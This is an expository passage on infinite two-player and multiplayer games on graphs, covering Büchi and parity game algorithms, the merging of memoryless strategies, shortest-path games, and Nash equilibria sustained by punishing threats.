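Stages such as ω, which have no immediate predecessor, also need an extra rule. For example, we can add a first player's vertex *w* whose only edges go to the vertices tᵢ. Each numbered round deletes only one of *w*'s successors, so *w* is in none of the numbered layers, but after all these rounds it has no successors left. Every move from *w* leads into an earlier layer, where the second player wins. At these stages we therefore add to the core every vertex that has lost all its successors, even if it is a target vertex. In a finite arena no vertex can be left without successors, because a first player's vertex joins a layer as soon as its last remaining successors do.

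With this rule, the proof works as before. The layers and ranks may now be infinite ordinals, but a sequence of (layer, rank) pairs still can't fall infinitely often without rising. The pair never rises, and it falls after every visit to the target, including visits to vertices added by the extra rule, so the play visits the target only finitely often. The first player's strategy also still works, because each descent through the ranks of an attractor is finite.

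### Running times

Let n be the number of vertices and m the number of edges. Each round computes two attractors in O(m) time, and every round except the last deletes at least one vertex, so the classical algorithm takes O(n·m) time.

Chatterjee and colleagues also give the bound O(b·m), where b is the number of target vertices. This holds because the first vertex a layer adds to its core must be a target. Any other vertex outside the core has been attracted to the target, so it has an edge that avoids the core if it belongs to the first player, and all its edges avoid the core if it belongs to the second. Such a vertex cannot be the first to join. If a layer contains no target vertices, it is therefore just the core, and the next round deletes nothing. Every round that deletes anything, except possibly the last, removes a target vertex, so there are at most b + 1 such rounds.

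The worst case occurs, for example, if we drop the x's from the infinite example and keep only the first r pairs tᵢ, dᵢ. This arena has 2r vertices and 3r − 1 edges. The algorithm deletes one pair per round and searches everything that is left each time, so its running time is quadratic in the size of the arena.

Chatterjee and colleagues avoid some of this repetition by starting the search from the non-target vertices outside Pre(T), where the first player cannot force a visit to T on the next move. Their algorithm does at most O(m) more work than the classical one, and on some families of arenas with two edges per vertex it takes linear rather than quadratic time. Its worst case is still O(n·m). A second algorithm in the same paper takes O(n·m·log δ / log n) time, where δ is the largest number of edges leaving any vertex. For constant δ this is O(n²/log n), a bound that was already known.

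Chatterjee and Monika Henzinger (2011) made the larger improvement in *An O(n²) Time Algorithm for Alternating Büchi Games*. (Thomas Henzinger co-wrote the 2008 paper.) For arenas with on the order of n² edges, their algorithm reduces the time from O(n³) to O(n²).

A layer doesn't have to start from the whole core. The proof for the second player needs only a non-empty trap for the first player that contains no target vertices, and a small one may take much less time to find. Chatterjee and Henzinger therefore keep about log n thinned-out copies of the arena, the i-th with at most 2ⁱ⁺¹·n edges, and search the sparsest copy first. They treat vertices with too many missing edges as possible escapes for the first player, so the search never accepts a false trap. If it first succeeds in copy i, the trap has at least 2ⁱ⁻¹ vertices, or an earlier search would have found it. The searches up to that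 point take O(2ⁱ·n) time, which is O(n) for each vertex in the trap. The algorithm deletes each vertex at most once, so the total time is O(n²).

They also show how to update the first player's winning region when a designer adds choices for the system one by one, or removes them one by one, while the environment's moves stay the same. Each update takes O(n) time on average over the whole sequence.

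O(n²) still appears to be the best bound for arenas in general, with O(n²/log n) for those with a constant number of edges per vertex. Work from 2026 still often uses the simpler method. *Rabin Games Revisited* solves at most n reachability games in sequence, so its time bound is n times the size of the game. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* gives an O(n²) bound for Büchi and co-Büchi games, but it counts operations on whole sets of vertices, so this bound is not comparable with that of Chatterjee and Henzinger.

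### Büchi games as parity games with two priorities

In a *parity game*, each vertex has a natural number called its *priority*, and only finitely many priorities are used. The first player wins a play if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. A Büchi objective is the special case in which target vertices have priority 2 and all others have priority 1. For a co-Büchi objective, target vertices have priority 1 and all others have priority 0.

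In a *weak* parity game, the highest priority that occurs at least once decides the winner. A reachability game is therefore a weak parity game in which target vertices have priority 2 and all others have priority 1. According to *Lasso Games* (2026), Löding and Thomas solved weak parity games in polynomial time by recursively computing attractors of the highest priorities.

Emerson and Jutla, and independently Mostowski, proved in 1991 that both players have memoryless winning strategies in parity games. Zielonka's 1998 paper on infinite games on finitely coloured graphs gave a proof for infinite arenas that combines attractors with induction on the number of priorities. With priorities 1 and 2, one step of this induction removes the first player's attractor of the vertices with priority 2. Every remaining vertex has priority 1, so the second player wins every play in the remaining game.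 Main obtains memoryless uniformly winning strategies for Büchi and co-Büchi games in arbitrary arenas as a special case of the theorem on parity games.

The general theorem is much stronger, but parity games also seem harder to solve. The problem is in both NP and coNP, because the winner has a memoryless strategy, and we can verify in polynomial time that this strategy wins by examining the cycles it leaves. Emerson and Jutla asked in 1991 whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) presents one with running time O(n²·(n + m)), but researchers do not seem to have adopted it. Two later papers, *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026) and *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026), still cite only quasipolynomial algorithms, whose running time has an exponent that grows with the logarithm of the input size. The *OpenAI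 Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an internal OpenAI model, also includes quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games and for games with chance moves or long-run average payoffs.

If the number of priorities grows more slowly than log n, the bounds in *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* imply a running time of m·n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that tends to 0 as n grows. This is only slightly more than the O(n·m) of the classical algorithm for two priorities.

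## Merging strategies, and games where no single best threat exists

In reachability and Büchi games, ranks and layers give each player one memoryless strategy that wins from their whole winning region. For other objectives, we may know only that each vertex in the region has a memoryless strategy that wins from it. If the objective is prefix independent, we can always merge these strategies into one that wins from the whole region. If the players care about the cost of reaching a target, merging can fail, and the second player may not even have a best strategy from a single vertex.

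### How to merge memoryless strategies

Taking each vertex's move from the strategy chosen for that vertex may not produce a winning strategy, because moves from different winning strategies can form a losing cycle, as in the Büchi game where players 2 and 3 could each rely on the other to move to *q*.

We can avoid this by putting the strategies in a fixed order.

1. For every vertex *u* from which the player has a memoryless winning strategy, choose one and call it σ_u.
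2. Put these vertices in a *well-order*, an order in which every non-empty set has a least element. In a finite arena any numbering will do, and for infinite sets the axiom of choice provides a well-order. The *index* of σ_u is the place of *u* in this order.
3. Say that σ_u *can lead to* a vertex *v* if some history from *u* to *v* follows σ_u. At *v*, make the move of the strategy with the least index among those that can lead to *v*.

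The resulting strategy is memoryless because the choice at *v* depends only on *v*. There is a strategy to follow at every starting vertex *u*, since σ_u can lead to *u* itself.

To see that the merged strategy wins, we follow the index along a play. Suppose the player is using σ_u at *v*. Whoever moves next, the move is consistent with σ_u, so the next vertex is also reachable under σ_u, and the index there is the same or lower. The indices are well-ordered, so the index can fall only finitely many times, and the player eventually keeps using a single σ_u.

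Let *v* be a vertex that the play visits after the index has settled. Some history from *u* to *v* follows σ_u, and so does the rest of the actual play. Joining the two gives a play from *u* that follows σ_u, so the player wins it. The actual play differs from this one only in its finite beginning, so if the objective is prefix independent, the player wins the actual play too. The proof uses prefix independence only in this step.

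*Memoryless Determinacy of Infinite Parity Games* (Le Roux, 2018) proves a close variant, which Le Roux suspects is folklore. At each vertex, the player follows the least-indexed strategy that *wins* from there. *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (Berthon and Le Roux, 2026) cites an older proof in *On the positional determinacy of edge–labeled games* (Colcombet and Niwiński, 2006).

Merging also shortens proofs of determinacy. Le Roux first shows, by induction on the number of priorities, that in every parity game some player has a memoryless winning strategy from at least one vertex. Merging then gives each player one strategy for all the vertices where that player can win without memory. Suppose there are leftover vertices, from which neither player can win without memory. Each has a leftover successor, since otherwise one of the players could win from it without memory. The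 leftover vertices therefore form an arena of their own. By the first result, some player wins without memory from one of them in that arena. The opponent can leave this arena only by moving to a vertex from which that player wins without memory. The player therefore also wins without memory from the original vertex in the full arena, which contradicts its being left over.

### Repairing the argument for reachability

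For reachability objectives, which are not prefix independent, the merged strategy can lose. Suppose the only edge from the target *t* leads to *v*, and the first player can move from *v* back to *t* or to a vertex *d* whose only edge is a loop. A play from *t* has visited the target before anyone moves, so the strategy chosen for *t* may move from *v* to *d* and still win. If *t* comes first in the order, the merged strategy uses this move and loses from *v*.

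We fix this by ignoring what a strategy does after it reaches the target. We now say σ_u can lead to *v* only if some history from *u* to *v* follows σ_u and visits no target vertex before *v*. Suppose a play follows the new merged strategy from the winning region and never visits the target. As before, the index eventually stays at some σ_u. Extending a target-free history from *u* with the rest of the play gives a play from *u* that follows σ_u and never visits the target, which is impossible because σ_u wins from *u*.

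Safety objectives don't need this repair. A strategy that wins from *u* never leads into the target, so the merged strategy also avoids the target.

### Which objectives have strategies to merge

Merging requires memoryless winning strategies, and few objectives guarantee them to both players. Colcombet and Niwiński proved that a prefix-independent objective that depends only on edge labels guarantees them to both players in all arenas exactly when it is equivalent to a parity objective.

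If the labels are on the vertices instead, a few more objectives qualify. For example, suppose the first player wins if the labels *a* and *b* eventually alternate. With labels on edges, this objective requires memory even on a single vertex with one loop labelled *a* and another labelled *b*, because the player has to take the loops in turn. If *a* and *b* label two vertices, the player needs no memory and can always move to the other vertex. Berthon and Le Roux show that, for finitely many vertex labels, a prefix-independent objective qualifies exactly when it is a parity objective with priorities assigned to pairs of consecutive labels. In this example, the pairs *ab* and *ba* get priority 0, and *aa* and *bb* get priority 1.

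Merging also works for some strategies with memory. *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games* (Bose, Ibsen-Jensen et al., 2024) studies strategies that use the current vertex and the number of steps since the start. These strategies are memoryless in a larger arena whose vertices also record the number of steps, so we can merge them in that arena if the objective is prefix-independent.

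### When the beginning matters

The earlier example in which *a* and *b* both lead to *c* shows how merging fails without prefix independence. To win, the first player has to move from *c* to *d* after *a*, but to *e* after *b*. If *a* comes first in the order, the merged strategy moves from *c* to *d*, because the strategy chosen for *a* can lead to *c*. In the play from *b*, the index falls at *c* and then stays the same, as in the proof. But the last step of the proof replaces the initial *b* with *a*, which turns a play the first player loses into one the first player wins.

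*Positional ω-regular languages* (Casares and Ohlmann, 2024) gives an example with two vertices, both belonging to the first player. The player wins if the first edge of the play is labelled *a* and the second is labelled *b*. A memoryless strategy that wins from one vertex must take an *a*-edge there and a *b*-edge at the other, so no memoryless strategy wins from both.

They also describe a shortcut for objectives that have memoryless winning strategies in *every* arena. We add a vertex at which the opponent chooses a starting vertex in the player's winning region. The player can win from the new vertex, so some memoryless strategy wins from there. This strategy wins from every start the opponent could choose, provided that the extra vertex at the beginning doesn't affect who wins. Merging assumes memoryless winning strategies only in the arena at hand. In the example with *a*, *b* and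 *c*, the shortcut fails because the player would have to remember the opponent's choice when the token reaches *c*.

In 2005, Gimbert and Zielonka turned such observations into an exact criterion for finite arenas. Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues (2022) explain in *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* that both players have optimal memoryless strategies in all finite arenas if and only if each player's preferences over plays are *monotone* and *selective*. Roughly, preferences are monotone if changing the beginning of a play never reverses which of two continuations the player prefers, and selective if the player never gains by mixing different cycles. The example with *a*, *b* and *c* violates monotony, and the one with two labelled loops violates selectivity.

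Extra memory doesn't always restore uniformity. Bose and colleagues consider a player who collects a weight on every edge and wins if the limit superior of the running sum is at least 0. If every vertex has finitely many outgoing edges, the player can win from any given vertex of the winning region with a step counter and one extra bit of memory. But they construct an arena with infinitely many starting vertices where no strategy with a step counter and finite memory wins from all of them.

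### Reaching the target as cheaply as possible

In a *shortest-path game*, every edge has a natural number as its weight. The first player's cost is the sum of the weights up to the first visit to the target, or infinity if the token never gets there. The first player tries to minimize this cost, and the second player tries to maximize it.

The *value* of a vertex *v*, written val(*v*), is the lowest cost that the first player can guarantee from *v*, or infinity if the player cannot guarantee any finite cost. Main obtains the values from win-lose games, one for each number α, in which the first player wins if the cost is at most α. A finite history settles such a win, and Gale and Stewart proved in 1953 that games of this kind are determined. If val(*v*) is finite, the second player therefore has a strategy that makes the cost at least val(*v*). If val(*v*) is infinite, the second player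 can push the cost above any number α, but may need a different strategy for each α.

The first player has no such difficulty. One memoryless strategy achieves the value from every vertex and also reaches the target wherever the player can force a visit. The natural rule is to move from *v* to a successor *v′* with

val(*v*) = w(*v*, *v′*) + val(*v′*),

where w is the weight of the edge. But this rule alone isn't enough, because a loop of weight 0 satisfies the equation and the player could follow it forever. Main therefore deletes all moves of the first player that violate the equation, which changes neither the values nor the vertices from which the player can reach the target. In the remaining arena, the player follows a memoryless uniformly winning strategy for reachability.

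The token then reaches the target from every vertex of finite value. Each step from *v* to *v′* costs at most val(*v*) − val(*v′*), whichever player moves. Target vertices have value 0, so the total cost is at most the value of the starting vertex.

### An infinite value without an escape

The second player may have no optimal strategy. Consider the infinite arena with the vertex v∞, which has rank ω. At v∞ the second player chooses among v₁, v₂, v₃, …, and the first player can reach the target from v_k in k steps. Suppose the first player can also move from every v_k back to v∞, and every edge has weight 1.

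The value of v_k is k. The first player can go straight to the target, and the second player can make any detour through v∞ cost more than k by moving from there to v_k. The value of v∞ is infinite, because the second player can make the cost k + 1 for any k by moving to v_k.

The first player still reaches the target from v∞, at a cost of k + 1 if the second player moves to v_k. The second player can therefore make the cost as high as they like, but never infinite, even with memory.

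Even if we treat v∞ as an exception, no memoryless strategy secures the value from every vertex where the value is finite. The second player can secure the value from any single v_k by moving from v∞ to v_k. But a memoryless strategy must always move from v∞ to the same vertex v_m, and it then fails from v_{m+3}. The first player can go to v∞ in one step, the second player moves to v_m in another, and the walk to the target takes m more. The cost is m + 2, which is less than the value m + 3. If m = 5, for example, the first player can get from v₈ to the target for 7 instead of 8.

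Merging works especially badly here. If we order the vertices as v₁, v₂, v₃, …, the strategy chosen for v₁ comes first, and play under it can reach v∞. If that strategy moves from v∞ to v₁, the merged strategy does too, and the first player never has to pay more than 3 from any v_k. A strategy with unlimited memory can remember that the play started at v_k and move from v∞ to v_k, which secures the value from all these vertices.

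### Threats that are bad enough

A threat doesn't have to impose the highest possible cost. If a player would pay 12 by keeping to the agreed play, it is enough that every deviation costs at least 12. Main proves that threats of this kind always exist. For every number α, the second player has a memoryless strategy that

- keeps the token away from the target from every vertex where the second player can do so, and
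- makes the cost at least min(val(*v*), α) from every vertex *v*.

We define the strategy separately for three kinds of second player's vertices *v*.

1. If the second player can avoid the target from *v*, move to a successor from which this is still possible.
2. Otherwise, if some successor *v′* makes w(*v*, *v′*) + val(*v′*) as large as possible, move to such a successor.
3. Otherwise, these sums have no largest element, so they are unbounded. Move to a successor *v′* for which the sum is at least α.

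The strategy has the first property because rule 1 keeps the token in a trap that contains no target vertex.

For the second property, let m(*v*) = min(val(*v*), α). We show that every step from *v* to *v′* before the target satisfies

m(*v*) ≤ w(*v*, *v′*) + m(*v′*).

Since weights are never negative, this holds whenever w(*v*, *v′*) + val(*v′*) is at least val(*v*) or at least α. One of these is true at every vertex:

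- If *v* belongs to the first player, that player could move to *v′* and guarantee a cost of w(*v*, *v′*) + val(*v′*), so this sum is at least val(*v*).
- Under rule 1, val(*v′*) is infinite, so the sum is at least α.
- Under rule 2, the sum is the largest among all successors. The first player can guarantee this largest sum by playing optimally after the second player's move, so it is at least val(*v*).
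- Under rule 3, the sum is at least α by the choice of *v′*.

Suppose a play from *v* first reaches the target at *t*. Adding the inequalities along the way shows that the cost plus m(*t*) is at least m(*v*). Since val(*t*) = 0, we have m(*t*) = 0, so the cost is at least min(val(*v*), α). If the play never reaches the target, its cost is infinite, so the bound still holds.

In the v∞ arena with α = 12, the second player can always move from v∞ to v₁₁, which makes the cost from v∞ 12. From v₁₄, the first player can detour through v∞ for a cost of 13 instead of the value 14, but this is still above the threshold.

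Rule 1 is necessary because an infinite value doesn't guarantee that the second player can avoid the target. Suppose the second player can move from *z* either to v∞ or to a vertex *d* whose only edge is a loop. Both successors have infinite value, so rule 2 would allow either move, but only the move to *d* keeps the token away from the target. The difference matters when the agreed play never takes a player to their target, because that player would gain from reaching it at any finite cost.

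### When the second player has finitely many choices

This difficulty doesn't arise if each of the second player's vertices has finitely many successors, as in every finite arena. Rule 3 then never applies, because a finite set of sums has a largest element. The other two rules don't depend on α, so the same strategy works for every threshold and therefore secures the full value wherever the value is finite.

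It remains to show that the second player can avoid the target from every vertex of infinite value. Main proves this using König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree has an infinite branch if every node has finitely many children. Suppose the first player has a strategy that reaches the target from *v*. The histories that follow this strategy from *v* up to the first visit to the target form a tree. The tree branches only where the second player moves, so every node has finitely many children. An infinite tree would therefore have an infinite branch, which would be a play that follows the strategy but never reaches the target. No such play exists, so the tree is finite and has a path of maximum cost. The first player can guarantee a cost no higher than that maximum, so the value of *v* is finite.

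In such an arena, the second player thus has one memoryless strategy that is optimal from every vertex.

### Uniformity in games with chance moves

Uniformity is harder to achieve when some moves are random and the first player tries to maximise the probability of reaching the target. Kiefer and colleagues study such games on countable arenas, where a strategy is *ε-optimal* if it guarantees a probability within ε of the best possible one. Ornstein proved in 1969 that if there is no opponent, the first player has a single memoryless strategy that is ε-optimal from every vertex. With an opponent and finitely many moves at each vertex, there is still a memoryless ε-optimal strategy for each starting vertex. But Kiefer and colleagues construct an arena where no memoryless strategy, even a randomised one, is ε-optimal from all vertices at once. With one bit of memory, which the opponent may see,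 the first player does have a strategy that is ε-optimal from every vertex. The second player, who minimises the probability, has a deterministic memoryless strategy that is optimal from every vertex. If the second player's vertices can have infinitely many successors, however, finite memory may not be enough for that player to have even an ε-optimal strategy, although a step counter is.

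## Turning the second player's strategy into a threat

Suppose the players in the running arena agree on the play *s*, *u*, *x*, *q*, *q*, *q*, … . Players 2 and 3 reach their target *q*, but player 1 never reaches *p* and can leave the play at *s* or at *x*. The agreement is stable only if leaving does not help player 1. The others can ensure this by playing their winning strategy from the coalition game for player 1, moving from *y* to *z* and from *z* to *n*.

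If player 1 moves from *s* to *y*, player 2 moves to *z* and player 3 moves to *n*. If player 1 waits until *x* and then moves to *z*, player 3 again moves to *n*. Player 1 loses in both cases, and player 3 doesn't need to know where player 1 left the play. Player 2 could also leave, by moving from *u* to *n*, but would give up a win. Player 3 owns no vertex on the play before *q* and so cannot leave it. The agreed play is therefore the outcome of a Nash equilibrium.

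### Following a play and punishing whoever leaves it

The general construction starts with any play v₀v₁v₂…, which we call the *intended play*.

1. For each player *i*, solve the coalition game for *i* and choose a memoryless uniformly winning strategy for the second player. This is the punishing strategy against *i*.
2. As long as the token has followed the intended play, the owner of the current vertex makes the next move of that play.
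3. When the token first leaves the intended play, the deviator is the owner of the vertex it has just left.
4. From then on, all the other players follow the punishing strategy against the deviator.

It doesn't matter what the deviator's strategy prescribes after step 3. We can also skip step 1 for players who win the intended play, because they have nothing to gain by leaving it.

*On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) records who deviated with a function P on histories. P(h) is ⊥, meaning "nobody", as long as h is a prefix of the intended play. When the token first leaves that play, P(h) becomes the owner of the vertex it left from, and it never changes again. The others therefore keep punishing the deviator even if the token returns to the intended play. They also ignore any second deviator, which is harmless because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one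 player at a time.

Step 3 works because only one player moves at a time, everyone sees the move, and the intended play allows only one move at each step. If players may randomise, deviations can be harder to detect. In *Perfect Information Stochastic Games and Related Classes*, Thuijsman and Raghavan (1997) study two-player games with chance moves in which one player may have to randomise between several moves. This player can deviate by changing the probabilities without making a forbidden move. The opponent has to compare move frequencies with the agreed probabilities, and can detect a profitable deviation only in the long run, with probability close to 1. For these games, Thuijsman and Raghavan obtain ε-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small ε by deviating, rather than exact equilibria.

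### Splitting the coalition's strategy among its members

In the original game, the members of the coalition make their moves separately. We split a memoryless strategy for the coalition by giving each member the moves at that member's own vertices, and each of them then has a memoryless strategy. For example, one punishing strategy against player 1 in the running arena splits as follows:

| Member | Moves against player 1 |
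|---|---|
| player 2 | *u* → *x*, *y* → *z*, *h* → *p* |
| player 3 | *z* → *n* |

The members have to agree on the strategy in advance, but they don't need to communicate during play, because each of them sees who left the intended play and where the token is now.

This splitting can fail when players move simultaneously. Thuijsman and Raghavan give a three-player game in which player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of only 1/2, but the other two cannot hold player 1 below 3/4 if they randomise independently. The same values arise when all three players choose heads or tails at the same time, and player 1 gets 0 if all three choices agree and 1 otherwise.

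If players 2 and 3 could secretly toss one coin and both choose the result, player 1 would get 1/2 on average. If each tosses a separate coin, all three choices agree with probability 1/4, so player 1 gets 3/4. Other probabilities don't help, because player 1 can then choose the side on which the other two are less likely to agree. Players 2 and 3 therefore can't carry out their best joint threat by randomising independently. This problem doesn't arise in a game where players take turns, because the coalition doesn't need to randomise.

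### What uniformity and memorylessness save

If the coalition had a different winning strategy for each vertex, its members would have to remember where the deviation happened in order to use the right one. In an infinite arena, there might be infinitely many such vertices, and a finite-memory strategy could not distinguish them all. With a uniformly winning strategy, the members don't need to remember the vertex, because the same strategy wins from every vertex where the coalition can win.

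*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games* gives the construction for all prefix-independent Borel objectives, where the coalition's strategy may depend on the whole history since the deviation. If that strategy is memoryless, it depends only on the current vertex. A player's machine then needs only one punishing state for each possible deviator, in addition to the states that track the intended play.

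The players generally do have to remember who deviated. The following arena is a simplified version of an example by Main.

| Vertex | Owner | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | player 2 | *b*, *c* |
| *b* | player 3 | *t1*, *c* |
| *c* | player 1 | *t2*, *t3* |
| *t1*, *t2*, *t3* | anyone | only a loop |

Each player *i* wants to reach *ti*, and the intended play is *a*, *b*, *t1*, *t1*, … . If player 2 moves from *a* to *c*, player 1 has to punish this by moving to *t3*. If player 3 moves from *b* to *c*, player 1 has to move to *t2*. A memoryless strategy for player 1 would always make the same move from *c*, so either player 2 or player 3 could win by going there. A memoryless randomised strategy also fails, because at least one of them could go there and win with positive probability instead of losing for certain.

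In the first example, *s*, *u*, *x*, *q*, …, the players don't need punishing states, because punishment happens only at *y* and *z*, which are not on the intended play.

### The plays that threats can sustain

For each player *i*, let W_i be the first player's winning region in the coalition game for *i*. In the running arena, W₁ is {*p*, *g*, *h*}, while W₂ and W₃ are both {*q*}.

Suppose every player in a finite or infinite arena has a reachability, Büchi or co-Büchi objective. Main proves that a play is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium from its first vertex if and only if the play never visits W_i for any player *i* who loses it.

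A play that violates the condition is not an equilibrium outcome. Suppose player *i* loses the play v₀v₁v₂…, but some v_ℓ lies in W_i. In any strategy profile with this outcome, player *i* can follow the original strategy until the token reaches v_ℓ, then switch to a strategy that wins the coalition game from there. The coalition could make the same moves in that game as the other players' strategies prescribe after this history, so the rest of the play satisfies *i*'s objective.

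The whole play is a finite prefix followed by this winning part. The prefix cannot undo a later visit to a reachability target, and it does not change whether the play visits a set infinitely often. So player *i* also wins the whole play, and the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

**A play that satisfies the condition is an equilibrium outcome.** Suppose the players use the construction above, with this play as the intended play. If nobody deviates, it is the outcome. Players who win it cannot gain by deviating, so let *i* be a player who loses it.

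Suppose *i* changes strategy and the token leaves the intended play. The other players follow the intended play until then, so the token leaves it from some vertex v_ℓ that *i* owns. By assumption, v_ℓ is not in W_i, and the coalition game is determined, so v_ℓ is in the coalition's winning region. The punishing strategy is uniformly winning, so it wins from v_ℓ. Player *i* chose the move out of v_ℓ, so that move is consistent with the punishing strategy, as are all the moves after it. Player *i* therefore loses the play that starts at v_ℓ.

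We still have to add the beginning v₀…v_{ℓ−1}. If *i* has a reachability objective, the beginning contains no target vertex, because *i* loses the intended play. If *i* has a Büchi or co-Büchi objective, the beginning doesn't affect who wins. In every case *i* still loses, so *i* gains nothing by deviating.

Both parts of the proof apply to one losing player at a time, so players in the same game can have different types of objectives. The argument that violations rule out an equilibrium also holds for strategies with unlimited memory, so memoryless threats can sustain every play that more complicated threats can.

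The play *s*, *y*, *h*, *g*, *h*, *g*, … in the running arena fails the test because player 1 loses it even though it visits *h*, which is in W₁. No threat by player 2 or 3 can keep player 1 from moving from *g* to *p*.

Player 2 owns *h*, but player 1 fails to use the winning position. In general, if an opponent of *i* owns a vertex in W_i, all its successors are also in W_i, unless *i* has a reachability objective and has already won. So a play that *i* loses after entering W_i either leaves W_i by one of *i*'s own moves or stays there forever without *i* making the progress needed to win.

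### Randomised strategies and chance moves

*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games* proves that, for finite arenas and prefix-independent objectives, if each player wins with probability 1 or loses with probability 1 in a randomised equilibrium, then some deterministic equilibrium has the same winners and losers. In the randomised equilibrium, the probability that a player *i* loses after the token has entered W_i must be zero, because otherwise *i* could gain by switching to a winning strategy as soon as the token enters W_i. Since this holds for every player, at least one play that can occur in the randomised equilibrium satisfies the theorem's condition and has the required winners and losers. Threats can then sustain that play in a deterministic equilibrium.

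Randomisation does matter for winning probabilities between 0 and 1. Suppose player 1 chooses between two vertices with loops. Both are targets for player 1, but only one is a target for player 2. Player 1 wins either way, and can give player 2 any winning probability by randomising. A deterministic equilibrium can only give player 2 a winning probability of 0 or 1.

Ummels (2010), in *Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, extends the test to finite arenas with chance moves and prefix-independent objectives. Suppose every player has a deterministic strategy. We can add threats to these strategies to obtain an equilibrium with the same probability distribution over plays if and only if, after every history that can occur under them, each player's probability of winning is at least what that player could guarantee against the coalition from the current vertex. Without chance moves, both probabilities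 are 0 or 1, and the condition fails exactly when a player who loses the play could have forced a win from one of its vertices.

### Why safety objectives need a different condition

Once the token visits a forbidden vertex, a player with a safety objective has lost permanently, even if the token later enters a region from which the player could easily avoid that vertex in a new game.

Suppose player 1 in the running arena now wants to avoid *y*, and the play starts at *y*. Player 1 loses immediately, but the token can never return to *y*, so every later vertex lies in player 1's winning region for the safety objective. Applying the previous condition to the whole play would reject every play from *y* and wrongly imply that the game has no equilibrium from there.

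Main therefore applies the condition only up to the first visit to the player's forbidden set. If every player has a safety objective, a play is an equilibrium outcome if and only if, for every losing player *i*, the play visits no vertex in W_i up to that first visit.

The proof changes in two places. First, to show that a violation rules out an equilibrium, we let player *i* switch to a winning strategy at a vertex of W_i before the play has visited a forbidden vertex. The play up to that point is safe, so *i* wins the whole play. Second, to show that the threats work, we consider when *i* deviates. If *i* deviates after the first visit to a forbidden vertex, *i* has already lost. If *i* deviates earlier, the coalition uses its attractor strategy to force a visit to the forbidden set.

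This restriction is unnecessary for co-Büchi objectives. A player who has already visited the target set many times can still win by making the visits stop, and so can deviate profitably from every vertex in W_i, however late the play reaches it.

### When players want to reach their targets cheaply

The threshold strategies from shortest-path games also work as threats. Suppose each player wants to reach a target as cheaply as possible, with edge weights that may differ from player to player. Let val_i(*v*) be the value of *v* in the coalition game for *i*. Main proves that a play is an equilibrium outcome if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

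- if the play never visits player *i*'s target, it contains no vertex from which *i* can force a visit;
- if it does visit *i*'s target, then at every vertex *v* up to the first visit, the cost that *i* still has to pay is at most val_i(*v*).

If the remaining cost at some vertex is higher than the value, *i* can lower its cost by switching to an optimal strategy there. Conversely, suppose the remaining cost never exceeds the value, and *i* has a total cost of 12 on the intended play but leaves it after incurring 5. The remaining cost on the intended play is 7, so the value of the vertex where *i* leaves is at least 7. From there, the coalition's threshold strategy with α = 12 guarantees that *i* incurs at least the smaller of this value and 12, and therefore at least 7 more. The total cost of the deviation is at least 12.

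The same threshold works wherever *i* leaves the play before reaching the target, because the remaining cost is never more than 12. The coalition therefore still needs only one memoryless strategy against each player. If the intended play never visits *i*'s target, the coalition relies on the fact that the threshold strategies also keep the token away from the target wherever possible.

In an infinite arena, we can't replace the condition for unvisited targets with a comparison of costs and values. For example, we can add a vertex *w* to the arena with v∞, where *w* belongs to player 1 and has a loop and an edge to v∞. If the token stays at *w* forever, player 1's cost is infinite. The value of *w* is also infinite, so the cost does not exceed it. But player 1 can gain by moving to v∞ and forcing a visit to the target from there.

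If every vertex has finitely many successors, this can't happen, and comparing costs with values is enough for all players.

### From repeated games to games on graphs

The idea of sustaining an agreement with punishments comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the same players play a game over and over. The best-known result about these games is the *folk theorem*. In one common version, where players care about their long-run average payoffs, an equilibrium can produce any achievable averages that give each player at least as much as that player would get under the worst punishment by the others. The players follow an agreed sequence of moves, and if one of them departs from it, the others punish that player from then on.

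In 1971, James Friedman published a version for players who discount future payoffs. His players punish by returning permanently to an equilibrium of the single game, which is milder than the worst possible punishment but is itself an equilibrium. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's 1994 textbook *A Course in Game Theory* covers the general theory, and Main and Ummels cite it as a source of the construction. Such strategies are also called *threat strategies* or *trigger strategies*.

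In a repeated game, the players face the same situation in every round, so the worst punishment for a given player is always equally bad. On a graph, how bad it is depends on the position of the token, so the condition for an equilibrium outcome must hold at every vertex of the play, not just at the start.

In 1997, Thuijsman and Raghavan used threats to prove that equilibria exist in finite turn-based games with chance moves and long-run average payoffs. They relied on Liggett and Lippman's 1969 theorem, which gives both sides a memoryless optimal strategy in each game between one player and the coalition of the others. Each player starts with their optimal strategy against the coalition. If some player *j* deviates, the others punish *j* by switching to their parts of the coalition's optimal strategy against *j*.

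The outcome of this construction results from strategies that the players chose as if everyone else were hostile, not from an intended play, so it may be worse than necessary. Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, give an example in which two players move the token back and forth between *a* and *b*. Player 1 can leave from *a* to *x*, and player 2 can leave from *b* to *y*. Both most prefer to continue forever, but player 1 prefers *x* to *y* and player 2 prefers *y* to *x*.

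If player 2 were hostile, player 1 could not rely on the token coming back from *b*, so player 1's optimal strategy is to move from *a* to *x* at once. Adding punishments to this strategy gives an equilibrium that ends in *x*. Continuing forever is also an equilibrium outcome, and both players prefer it. They can choose it if the construction starts from an intended play.

Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdzinski applied the method to games with objectives such as Büchi and parity (*On Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, 2004). Ummels found a gap in their proof. They had in effect assumed that adding threats to any optimal strategies gives an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

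In Ummels's counterexample, player 1 can move from *a* to *b* or to a vertex where both players lose. From *b*, player 2 can move to a vertex where both players win or to one where only player 1 wins. Player 1's optimal move is to *b*. Player 2 cannot guarantee a win from *a*, because player 1 could refuse to move to *b*. Every strategy is therefore optimal for player 2 from *a*, even the one that moves from *b* to the vertex where only player 1 wins. If player 2 uses that strategy, player 2 loses despite being able to force a win from *b*, so no threat can make this an equilibrium.

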